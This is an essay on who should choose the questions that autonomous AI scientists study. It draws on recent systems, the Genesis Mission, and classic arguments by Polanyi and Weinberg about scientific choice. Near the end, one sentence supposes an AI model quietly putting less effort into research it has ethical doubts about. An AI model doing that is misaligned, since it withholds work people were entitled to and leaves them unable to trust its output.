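# Who Should Set the Research Agenda of an Autonomous AI Scientist?

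## What is an AI scientist's research agenda, and why must anyone set it?

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out most steps of research, from hypothesis to written result, with little human help. Its research agenda is the set of questions it investigates and the share of money, machine time and laboratory space that each question receives. People have always had to set agendas for human researchers, through grant committees, company budgets and the curiosity of patrons. But a machine can now produce thousands of hypotheses and, in some fields, test a few of them without a person running the experiments.

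Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced one such machine on 30 September 2026. It studies baker's yeast. The researchers built it by adding language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a laboratory robot from an earlier drug-discovery project. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*. The software starts with a database of about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, such as which mutant strains tolerate which chemicals. One program searches those facts for recurring patterns, and a statistical model then links each pattern to the levels of amino acids inside the cells. For example, if strains that cope badly with lithium also tend to be low in the amino acid arginine, feeding yeast extra arginine might help it survive lithium.

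This procedure yielded 1,933 hypotheses. For each amino acid being tested, the system chose the hypothesis with the highest statistical weight. A language model drafted several experimental plans, a second model picked the best one, and a third turned it into a machine-readable protocol. Robots then grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared samples for chemical analysis, and software ran the statistics. The lithium prediction failed, but the results supported another prediction, that arginine would make caffeine more toxic to yeast. The system also derived a new hypothesis from the data on a failed prediction and found that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid, which nobody had shown before.

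The study covers nine hypotheses, eight tested in new experiments and one checked against existing data. People mixed the stock solutions, carried some plates and files between machines, and reviewed each plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the work needed no intellectual input from humans "beyond defining the framework's scope and limitations".

That exception covers much of the agenda. People chose yeast, limited the database to things their own laboratory could measure or change, and limited the experiments to pairings of a chemical stress with a nutrient. Even the aminoadipate result depended partly on what was in stock, because the system picked the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had available.

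### The terms

Ross King, who built Eve and is the senior author of the yeast study, defines an AI scientist more strictly in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). His definition requires a system that joins up scientific knowledge, hypotheses, experiments, interpretation and the revision of hypotheses, "with a specified degree of autonomy". He distinguishes it from an assistant, which works under close human direction; an agentic system, which runs long computational studies but need not act in the physical world; and a self-driving laboratory, which selects and runs experiments inside one defined domain. People also use the name more loosely, for systems as different as Sakana AI's software-only The AI Scientist and Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses. Some authors reject the word "scientist" for any machine, but the question of who picks the machine's topics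 arises whatever it is called.

King's definition doesn't specify where the topic comes from. A system could perform every step on the list without any control over what it studies. So it helps to distinguish a research area, such as how yeast copes with chemical stress, from a research question, which is a specific thing to find out within that area, such as whether extra arginine makes caffeine more toxic.

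At Chalmers, people fixed the area and the machine picked the questions. Scientists who use chatbots often do the reverse. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When exploring directions, these scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically brought the question or idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Asking for suggestions is not the same as handing over the decision, but the pattern shows that a project's area and its questions can come from different sources. Control over the area probably matters more, because a scientist or machine limited to questions about yeast cannot choose to study malaria.

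Significance is how much an answer would matter, and to whom, so two people can judge the same result differently without either being wrong about the science. Yeast that survives formic acid could be useful to a company that ferments plant waste, because such acids slow fermentation, but it's of little interest to someone waiting for a new antibiotic.

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or affects other people, as distinct from skill at making it. Even a yeast laboratory needs legitimacy when it uses money that others could have spent on something else. The funders of the Chalmers work included public research councils in Sweden and Britain, as well as a program that a private Swedish foundation pays for. If a hobbyist spends their own evenings and savings on yeast, nobody else has much standing to object. Hazardous experiments and shared instruments also raise the question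 of legitimacy, because people outside the laboratory carry some of the risk or lose their turn.

### Why cheap reasoning leaves the choice in place

Even if machines can now generate hypotheses with almost no effort, they still seem to need an agenda because they can't investigate everything. The yeast study had 1,933 hypotheses but only nine checks. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that experiments remain costly even with automation, and that scaling up will require strict selection.

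*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper written at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and dated October 2026, gives the general argument. DeBardeleben generously assumes that AI has overtaken people on quality, speed and cost in almost all scientific work that needs only a computer. Reasoning would then be abundant, but DeBardeleben argues that science would still be limited by what remained scarce: the selection of worthwhile questions, contact with the physical world, the checking of claims, and institutions with the authority to act and the duty to answer for their actions.

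In an imagined search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, teams of AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The program can afford to synthesize six, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Even then, a project leader may have to choose between the candidate that would teach the most and the one that an urgent mission needs. Accelerators have limited beam time, telescopes have limited nights, and some observations can't be made later if they are missed. Selection starts long before anything reaches a laboratory, because computing is also limited and money spent on one simulation can't be spent on another.

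DeBardeleben considers the objection that if reasoning becomes abundant, so does the reasoning needed to select questions and check answers. One reply is that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, which is hard to dispute. DeBardeleben also argues that authority and public legitimacy must come from an institution. This assumes more, since people disagree about whether a machine could ever hold authority over research. Choices are necessary either way. If 40 materials deserve a test and the instrument has room for two, 38 will wait, however good the chooser is. Better AI would improve the ranking, but it would also add materials to the list.

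Mathematical research can be done without a laboratory, because a computer can hold the problem, the attempted proof and the check, but human attention is still scarce. DeBardeleben reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from an internal model to which it had posed about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Somebody still had to choose the problems, and the slow part of the work is now formalizing the proofs, reviewing and correcting them, and absorbing them into the rest of mathematics.

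The difficulty of checking results also shapes the agenda. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that disciplines will speed up at different rates, depending on how well each can remove its validation bottlenecks, and that formal and theoretical fields may therefore gain most at first. A computer can check a formal proof immediately, but to check a predicted protein function, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system. If nobody sets the agenda deliberately, AI scientists will tend to work where answers are easy to verify, whether or not those answers matter most to anyone. This seems to be the best reason for somebody to set it.

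In experimental fields, validation is slow and expensive, so scientists are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis without sufficient reason to expect a finding, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This default is sensible for each laboratory, but it means the field as a whole rarely tests long shots. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. As long as they can't validate everything, they will also have to decide what to validate first.

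Some survey evidence suggests that scientists' backlog of untested hypotheses is already growing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that saved time verifying its output.

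These numbers come from people using AI tools, mostly at their own desks, so they apply to autonomous systems only by extension. They are also self-reported. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that participants were recruited through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent AI users. A longer backlog is a problem only if the hypotheses in it are good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine their quality, though many seemed worth considering. For the quarter whose backlog shrank, AI may have helped to clear it. The survey supports the modest claim that many scientists now generate ideas faster than they can test them.

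Codreanu thinks AI can help sort hypotheses by scoring them for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion should count, because one hypothesis may be easy to test and add little, while another is expensive, uncertain and possibly far more valuable. Most of the scientists in the survey said AI had made research in their field broader and more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. The trade-off may therefore already be shifting without anyone having decided that it should.

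### Three tests and four candidates

The people who build and review these systems generally say that humans should keep setting the research agenda. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, quotes King as saying that human scientists "remain essential for defining research priorities". Guo, Di and colleagues (December 2026), in the review *Autonomous scientific discovery*, likewise expect human researchers to remain central to framing problems and to accountability. In both cases, the humans are researchers. Elsewhere, King's reason is that people are still better than machines at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. This claim about ability could be correct without settling whether researchers have the right to decide for everyone else.

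Three questions apply to anyone or anything that might set the agenda. Does it know enough about what the research could achieve and what people need to choose well? Does it have the right to decide? Can others hold it accountable by demanding an explanation for its decision, judging that explanation, and imposing consequences if the explanation is poor?

Expertise, a legitimate claim to a say, and accountability can belong to different people, though they are easy to confuse because a good funding agency is supposed to have all three. Suppose a county buys a year of time on an AI-run laboratory to study its polluted wells. A retired toxicologist in another country knows better than anyone which compounds to test first, but nobody appointed her, and nobody can hold her accountable if her list turns out badly. The people who drink the water have the strongest claim to a say, but most of them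 couldn't tell a feasible experiment from a hopeless one. The county's contracts officer has to defend the spending in public and could lose his job over it, although he doesn't know the chemistry and didn't help choose the questions. Hiring the toxicologist as an adviser would supply the missing knowledge, but it wouldn't settle whether the residents should be able to overrule her.

There are four main candidates for setting the agenda. Scientists could decide among themselves by judging one another's proposals. The public could decide through elected governments or through small groups of citizens who learn about the issue first. If the market decided, AI scientists would work on whatever their owners expected buyers to pay for. Or the AI could decide, using its own measure of which questions are worth asking. In practice, several of them can share the authority, as in the yeast laboratory,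 where scientists set the boundaries and the software chose within them.

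## Who chooses the questions today?

People still choose the research area for most AI scientists, and they often choose which results to report. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three decisions: setting the research area, formulating and selecting a specific question within it, and selecting which outputs to report. In the best-known demonstrations, humans made the first and third decisions, and the AI had freedom only in the second.

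Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, for example, does machine-learning research entirely on computers, from the idea to the finished paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that a user first names a subfield of machine learning. The system then builds a collection of possible research directions, discards those too close to published work, runs experiments and writes up the results. For its main public test, the team prompted it with the limitations of deep learning, the theme of a workshop at a major machine-learning conference.

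The team selected the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three manuscripts, which it chose because they fitted the workshop's theme, had working code and were correctly formatted. One received an average score of 6.33 from the workshop's reviewers, which was probably high enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as it had promised to do with any machine-written paper. Yamada and colleagues point out that without the selection the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others and at greater cost. That fairly answers the suspicion that people improved the papers, but people still decided what the reviewers saw, and nobody can tell from three selected papers what the system tends to study when left alone.

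Google's Co-Scientist is designed to leave more decisions to people. A scientist types in a research goal, with any constraints, and a group of AI agents proposes hypotheses, criticizes them and ranks them. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report tests in three areas of biomedicine that the researchers had chosen. One test looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers had limited the system to a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Oncologists then read the 30 top-ranked candidates for leukaemia and picked five for laboratory tests, in which three inhibited cancer cells in a dish.

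The researchers also tried giving the system less guidance, asking it for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia and withholding expert feedback while it worked. Experts still reviewed the list and selected three to test. One of them, KIRA6, was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against the non-cancerous cells used for comparison. In another test, the question came from a group that had found the answer but not yet published it. The system took two days to propose the same explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. This is an impressive result, but people had already recognized that the problem was worth solving.

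### Letting the machine pick the question

Fujimura tested what happens when people set only a broad area, leave the specific question to the AI and report every run. The system was deliberately simple. A general-purpose coding agent received about 7,300 words of instructions and a separate procedure for finding a question. A second model criticized the agent's five best candidate questions, and a third reran the finished study and reviewed the draft.

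The instructions took 13 development runs to settle, and the part that changed most was the sentence or two about where to look. Six of the runs give an idea of the range:

| What the instructions said about the area | What the agent chose to study |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | A version of the birthday problem in probability |
| Computer science | Which items a computer should admit to its cache |
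| Computer science, with "problems of the AI era" welcome | Edits that coding agents silently misapply |
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI researchers | Whether AI agents check results less when they like the answer |
| Societal problems, using open data | Measurements of PFAS, a family of persistent pollutants, in drinking water |
| Recent technology applied to societal problems | Forecasts based on wastewater monitoring |

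The biggest shift came when Fujimura added a sentence inviting research on societal problems with open data. None of the 15 candidate questions in the previous run concerned society, but 14 of 15 did in the next run, with the same model and environment. However, the new instructions also removed the restriction to computer science, named a different readership and told the agent not to take its topics from the limits on its own storage and running time. Nobody tested these changes separately, so the whole shift can't be attributed to the added sentence, though it probably had some effect.

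The instructions also had unintended effects. When they described the readers as future AI research agents, one model wrote 16 of its 19 candidates about the behavior of AI models or about research practice. In another run, 7 of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or the removal of duplicates, which matched the kinds of constraint the instructions had placed on the run itself. The choice of model mattered too. Under the final Japanese instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 based 14 of its 15 candidates on Japanese institutions and data, whereas the runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol used none. A person can therefore influence an agenda unintentionally by mentioning a disk quota or choosing one supplier's model over another's.

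Fujimura then translated the instructions into English, froze them after a pilot and reported five consecutive runs, including the pilot. The research area was a new technology applied to a societal problem. All five runs produced a revised paper without research advice from a person. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, none of them about AI. Fujimura classified all 77 as being about society or the environment, in fields from flood and water management to cultural heritage.

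The agents' choices from this variety were much more alike. Four of the five studies used annual satellite "embeddings", which condense a year of observations of each patch of land into a short list of numbers. The agents asked whether these could help detect changes in tree cover, track the diversity of Swiss crops, find small wetlands, or match wetlands with similar water patterns. The fifth study was about weather forecasts.

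The runs were not supposed to have access to one another's work, although only the instructions and separate settings kept them apart. Fujimura attributes the convergence partly to the procedure and partly to the model. Each question had to involve a recent technology with publicly available outputs and have an answer that could be checked against public data. Few resources meet both conditions. In the last run, the second-highest-scoring question was whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, but the agent dropped it because it couldn't access the software. Wetlands had open data, though neither the person nor the agent had decided that wetlands matter more than birds.

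AI reviewers from two other model families rated the papers at or near workshop standard but low for novelty. In all but one of their 20 reviews, they judged that the study's design partly gave away the main answer. Fujimura reported the results before any human evaluation, and five runs with one research model are a small sample. Fujimura also disclosed deciding to count the pilot after seeing three of the later results. The experiment is decent evidence that an AI can pick a question and carry it through to a paper, but much weaker evidence of how much any particular wording changes the agenda, because the development runs had no controls.

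Fujimura concludes that leaving the question to the AI makes the human choice of area "small, explicit and testable". That seems right when the system's instructions are published, but a company or ministry could steer thousands of studies with one sentence in instructions it keeps private.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest program of this kind is the Genesis Mission, an American effort to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents for research. President Trump launched it in November 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 "challenges of national importance" for the mission to address, covering advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and work with other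 agencies to expand it. Agencies in the mission must use the platform for research aligned with the challenges, within the law and their budgets.

The energy secretary updates the list every year to reflect progress, national needs and the administration's research priorities. The order's procedure for choosing challenges includes no formal consultation with the public or scientists outside government, though staff at the national laboratories presumably supplied much of the detail.

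The first list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, came out in February 2026 with 26 entries, including fusion power, cheaper buildings, critical minerals and the unification of physics "from quarks to the cosmos". Eight depend on the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. By July the list had grown to 33, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported contributions from more than 15 agencies. The new entries include chronic disease, childhood cancer and the analysis of decades of space data.

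Scientists have more say at the next level down. The Energy Department invited applications and selected 278 projects, so researchers could propose their own questions as long as they fit a challenge. The AI agents mostly choose at a lower level still. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, a group of agents plans, evaluates and improves ways of separating valuable metals from waste, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The group has recovered magnesium from the salty water that oil and gas wells bring up. The agents can decide which conditions to try next, but not whether the country needs something else more than magnesium.

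Britain has left more of the choice to applicants. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk research, held an open call for teams building AI scientists. It received 245 proposals and early in 2026 chose 12, giving each about £500,000 for nine months of work. The teams brought their own scientific problems, such as how best to make quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals). The agency decided which teams to fund, but it didn't start with a list of national problems.

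### What the companies say

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have science programs, but they describe the division of labor between scientists and AI differently. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) presents the system as a partner for researchers and makes users responsible for any decisions based on its output. The scientist chooses the goal, but the company has added software that flags unethical research goals, which gives it something like a veto. It has also previewed a version with a drug company, an agricultural company and the US national laboratories in the Genesis Mission, all of which get their goals from quite different sources.

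In *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT-5*, published in November 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote that scientists set the agenda by defining the questions, choosing the methods and checking the results. That describes a scientist working directly with the model reasonably well, but it fits less well with the mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026. Mathematicians had posed the problems over the years, but OpenAI decided which ones the AI would work on.

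Anthropic has opened its own molecular biology laboratory. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that agents running on the company's Claude models read the literature on hard biological problems and form hypotheses, and human scientists then test what the agents report. In September, Anthropic announced the laboratory's first discovery, a previously undescribed repeating pattern around a known enzyme, which 950 agents found in a 21-hour search. The company compared it to the pattern that led to the gene-editing method CRISPR.

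Some biologists were annoyed. One wrote that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. If the biologist is right, the agents had found something new but had not yet shown that it matters. Someone still has to work out what the enzyme does and whether anyone can use it.

When outsiders use their systems, these companies mostly provide a tool, and the user's employer or funder decides what to use it for. When a company runs the laboratory or poses the problems, it makes that decision itself. Like a private foundation, Anthropic doesn't owe biologists an explanation for studying one family of enzymes and ignoring another.

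### Does the infrastructure capture the agenda?

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, thinks that programs like Genesis threaten researchers' freedom to choose their own questions. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), he points out that nobody has ever been in charge of science as a whole. Governments and funders exert pressure, but thousands of researchers also follow their own curiosity, including into subjects that no committee has endorsed. He lists penicillin, prions, the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers and the cosmic microwave background as discoveries that nobody had planned.

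He argues that an AI infrastructure on the scale of Genesis results from decisions by a few political and industrial actors and reflects their interests and blind spots. Once it becomes the main way of doing science, research outside its agenda will be slower, less visible and harder to fund, even if no one forbids it. The infrastructure also outlasts the administration that built it and limits what later ones can do. Commercial partners prefer questions that computers can handle and that someone can profit from.

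The evidence from Genesis partly supports Jeannot. According to a summary in the American Institute of Physics's policy newsletter, the executive order committed no money of its own and directed the science adviser to work with agencies on funding opportunities and prizes. Existing programs have since begun to align with Genesis. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American basic research, now channels proposals that fit Genesis through its ordinary programs. UIDP, an organization that connects universities with companies, adds that a national pool of AI computing for researchers "increasingly appears" to serve Genesis alone. This is one organization's impression, but it matches the kind of pull Jeannot predicts.

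Politics is also visible in the list itself. The July edition of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* justifies the challenge on chronic disease partly by citing the Make America Healthy Again Commission, a Trump administration body that had declared childhood chronic disease a national emergency. Chronic disease is a good subject for research, but the administration of a different president might have declared a different emergency.

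Jeannot's most specific charge is that climate science is missing from Genesis, and that the omission is deliberate. The official list mostly supports the claim that it is missing. The word "climate" doesn't appear anywhere in February's 26 challenges or in any of July's 33 titles. The closest entry is "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy", which covers clouds, water flows and the wider water cycle and would use the department's Earth system model. But its stated purpose is to help expand energy production by predicting water supplies over weeks to years, whereas climate change mostly happens over decades. Another challenge aims to extract more oil, gas and geothermal heat.

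Fusion, nuclear power and a better grid could still reduce emissions, whatever the official reason for pursuing them. In the July expansion, which came after Jeannot's essay, NASA and the Energy Department are searching 150 petabytes of data for discoveries in several fields. The White House names Earth science as one of them, so some climate research could happen there. It is therefore fairer to say that Genesis has no challenge devoted to climate science than that it excludes the subject. The list of challenges doesn't show why climate science is missing, but Jeannot's explanation is plausible, because the order requires the energy secretary to keep the challenges aligned with the administration's priorities and, as Jeannot notes, this administration has downgraded climate research.

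His wider argument depends on how much freedom the older system allowed and how much of it Genesis removes, both of which are hard to measure. One of his own examples counts against his argument. The two radio astronomers who found the cosmic microwave background worked for Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, and used an antenna built for satellite communication. An institution with a mission can still produce surprises if it gives its staff time to investigate an unexplained hiss. A defender of Genesis might say that its list of goals is less worrying than whether its 278 projects leave any such time.

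The case for state missions is that some problems need more data, machines and patience than any university or company can bring together. The White House compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project and says it will multiply the return on public investment in research. A more modest argument is that the American government holds decades of scientific data that nobody else could assemble, and the platform would let researchers use them together. The government also has problems of its own, such as the roughly 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste that the U.S. Department of Energy holds in tanks, part of a cleanup that the department estimates will cost $540 billion.

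A government can also fund research that companies avoid because it would have too few customers. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that 95% of roughly 10,000 rare diseases have no viable treatment, partly because their markets are small. Childhood cancers present a similar problem because they are hundreds of distinct diseases, each with few patients. Thousands of researchers pursuing their own interests might never pool the records needed to study them. An elected government also has to face voters, unlike the leaders of a scientific field.

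This is a good argument for having some missions, but it doesn't show that one administration's list should govern access to the main research machines, which is mostly what worries Jeannot. A mission that reserved part of its computing time for questions outside the list would meet much of his objection. King, who is far more enthusiastic about AI scientists than Jeannot, also warns that they could concentrate scientific power.

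### Narrowing without a planner

Research can converge even when no government or company directs it. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, and checked its classifications against experts' judgments. They then represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how much of the space was covered by research that used AI and research that didn't.

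Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% contraction in the range of topics they studied as a group, and with a 22% fall in how much scientists engaged with one another's work. Hao, Xu and colleagues attribute the contraction to a drift toward areas that are rich in data, where AI tools have the most to work with.

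The study is observational, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of people and fields that took up AI early. The contraction is also modest, at under 5%, and most of the papers come from people using AI as a tool, often years before anyone had built an agent that could run a study by itself. Still, the explanation resembles what happened in Fujimura's final runs, where the agents considered many societal problems but kept returning to the satellite data. It is also compatible with the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, in which most scientists said AI had made their field broader, because scientists may be moving into subjects that are new to them but choosing the same ones as each other.

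If data-rich areas attract both human and machine researchers, whoever decides which data to collect and publish helps set the agenda. A ministry that publishes its wetland maps will probably prompt more research on wetlands, whether or not it considered that research a scientific priority.

A model's leanings might also affect which work gets done. If the model put less effort into research it had ethical doubts about, people could choose the topic and still not get the research they asked for.

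## Should scientists decide among themselves?

Many scientists believe that research goes best when they choose their own problems and judge one another's work. The classic defense of this view is Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962). Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, begins by contrasting science with shelling peas. People shelling peas get through the same number whether or not they can see each other, but scientists who couldn't learn of each other's results would soon use up the problems they already had, and progress would stop.

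Polanyi imagines a group that has to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work separately, few of anyone's pieces will fit together. Giving each helper a copy of the whole set isn't much better, because the group will hardly outdo its best member working alone. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, because whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next piece that has become possible. He calls this coordination by "mutual adjustment". Scientists adjust to each other's published results, much as buyers and sellers adjust to prices.

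Nobody knows what the finished puzzle looks like, so the work can only advance step by step, and each step goes best if the person most competent to take it decides on it. That is usually someone who has been watching that part of the puzzle. A director who gave all the orders could use only what one person can see, so the group would become about as effective as the director. Polanyi wrote that central control would "paralyse" the group's cooperation.

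The argument also depends on scientists choosing well when nobody directs them. Polanyi thinks they look for problems that are difficult but within their ability, and judge a problem's importance by shared standards. By these standards, a contribution should be plausible, scientifically valuable and original. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to wider theory and the intrinsic interest of the subject. He measures originality by how much the contribution would surprise other scientists. He thinks science needs the tension between the first two standards, which encourage conformity, and originality, which rewards dissent.

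No one knows enough to apply these standards to all of science, but scientists can usually judge the fields next to their own. These overlapping judgments form a chain linking fields as distant as astronomy and medicine, and a common scientific opinion emerges from them. Funders should follow that opinion, moving money from exhausted subjects to those where the best work is happening.

Polanyi's argument explains very well why a minister shouldn't pick a chemist's next experiment, but it is less convincing about which subjects deserve money. People working on a jigsaw all want to complete the same picture. A research funder has to choose between puzzles, and people who agree on how to do a puzzle may still disagree about which one to choose. Polanyi's standards don't include how many people need the answer. He also explicitly excludes research in industrial and government laboratories, where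 many AI scientists now work.

His historical evidence is thin too. In 1945, the committee that advised on government grants to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national science academy, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and thought it vague and trivial, and the exercise had almost no effect. He took this as proof that a central authority can't effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science, but it seems to be better evidence that one committee wrote a bad list.

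### Freedom, planning and a compromise

Polanyi was arguing against a movement to plan science for the public good. Its best-known British advocate was J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal argued that unplanned science wasted talent and too often served profit and war, and that society should organize it to meet human needs. Reports of Soviet planning encouraged the movement. Polanyi pointed out that the Soviet authorities had stopped genetics research for 25 years. That is a good reason to fear a single planner, but it doesn't rebut Bernal's complaint that scientists left to themselves may neglect what people need.

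Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the Second World War, made a more practical case for freedom in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He told the president that new treatments, industries and weapons all depend on new knowledge, which can come only from basic research, meaning research that seeks to understand nature without a particular use in mind. Because Bush defended scientists' freedom by promising benefits to the public, the public can reasonably ask whether those benefits arrive.

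Britain's compromise is the Haldane principle, under which ministers set the research budget and broad priorities, and researchers decide which proposals to fund. It is named after Richard Haldane, who chaired a 1918 inquiry into the organization of government, and Parliament wrote a version of it into law in 2017. In the Genesis Mission, the government similarly chooses the challenges and scientists propose projects within them. It is hard to say how narrow a priority can be before the minister is effectively choosing the project.

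### Why a field can't judge its own importance

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, wanted to help governments choose between whole fields, such as oceanography and particle physics. His *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) separates internal criteria from external ones. The internal criteria are whether the field is ready for progress and whether its researchers are competent, which only people who know the field well can judge. The external criteria concern why anyone should pay for the work. They are technological merit (how far the research serves a worthwhile practical goal), scientific merit (how much it helps neighboring sciences), and social merit (how much it serves human welfare and values).

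A panel of oceanographers will nearly always recommend more money for oceanography. Weinberg writes that on such panels "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Specialists also tend to share unstated assumptions, so a referee can check whether a paper follows the field's rules without asking whether the rules are any good. Scientists from neighboring fields should therefore help judge even scientific merit. Weinberg wanted low-energy physicists on the panels that judged high-energy physics, and people from nuclear energy on the panels that judged low-energy physics.

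He then graded some fields. Molecular biology got an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics had excellent people and endless interesting problems, but he thought it had little bearing on other sciences, did essentially nothing directly for human welfare and took talent that other fields needed. In Weisskopf and Weinberg (1964), *Two open letters*, Victor Weisskopf of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, accepted all three external criteria but disagreed with the assessment of his own field.

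Good criteria make a disagreement easier to follow, but they don't remove the judge's bias. Weinberg admitted to a bias toward nuclear energy and gave it high marks. He predicted that a modest effort could produce reactors within 10 or 15 years that would tap enough fuel for millions of years. More than 60 years later, such reactors supply only a tiny share of the world's electricity.

Social merit was the hardest criterion to apply, and Weinberg asked who should define a society's values but didn't really answer. In his sequel, according to the reader's notes in *Criteria for scientific choice I II*, he argued that non-scientists should help decide on applied research, because it competes with other ways of reaching the same goal. For instance, money for inventing a better contraceptive could instead pay for distributing existing ones.

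Weinberg was happy for society to support small projects on their quality alone, as it supports musicians, but hard choices arise when science makes serious demands on society's resources. Judged by their demands on resources, a laboratory running an AI scientist on its own computers needs little outside approval for its topics, while a national network of robotic laboratories needs a lot.

### How well do panels choose?

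The case for letting scientists decide rests largely on their ability to recognize good research. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer et al., 2018) tested that ability by recreating the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The study compared ratings and written critiques from 43 reviewers on the same 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed.

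Discussion helped less than the reviewers might have thought, because it increased agreement within panels but not between them. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel and −0.05 between different panels.

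This was a hard test, because the NIH had eventually funded all these applications, according to UW–Madison, where Pier was a doctoral student. The excellent ones had won funding straight away, and the good ones only after revision. Reviewers agree more when the pool also contains weak proposals. However, in a larger experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three NIH proposals from a set of 48, half of which had failed to win funding, and their agreement was also low. Much of a funder's job when money is short is also to separate good proposals from excellent ones.

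Reviewers agree somewhat more in everyday reviewing. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so retraining them wouldn't help much. Hesselberg and colleagues also point out that disagreement can be useful, and that very high agreement may mean the reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

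Reviewers could disagree a lot and still be right on average. Among more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents, even among applicants with similar records and institutions. But the relationship is too weak to predict much about any single grant. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an analysis of 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, in which scores were barely better than chance at identifying which grants would lead to a highly cited paper.

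Studies like these usually can't show how rejected projects would have turned out, because most of those projects never happen. Wang avoided this problem by studying 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected, many of which people later cited. The aim was to test the reasoning behind the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used such a rule since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

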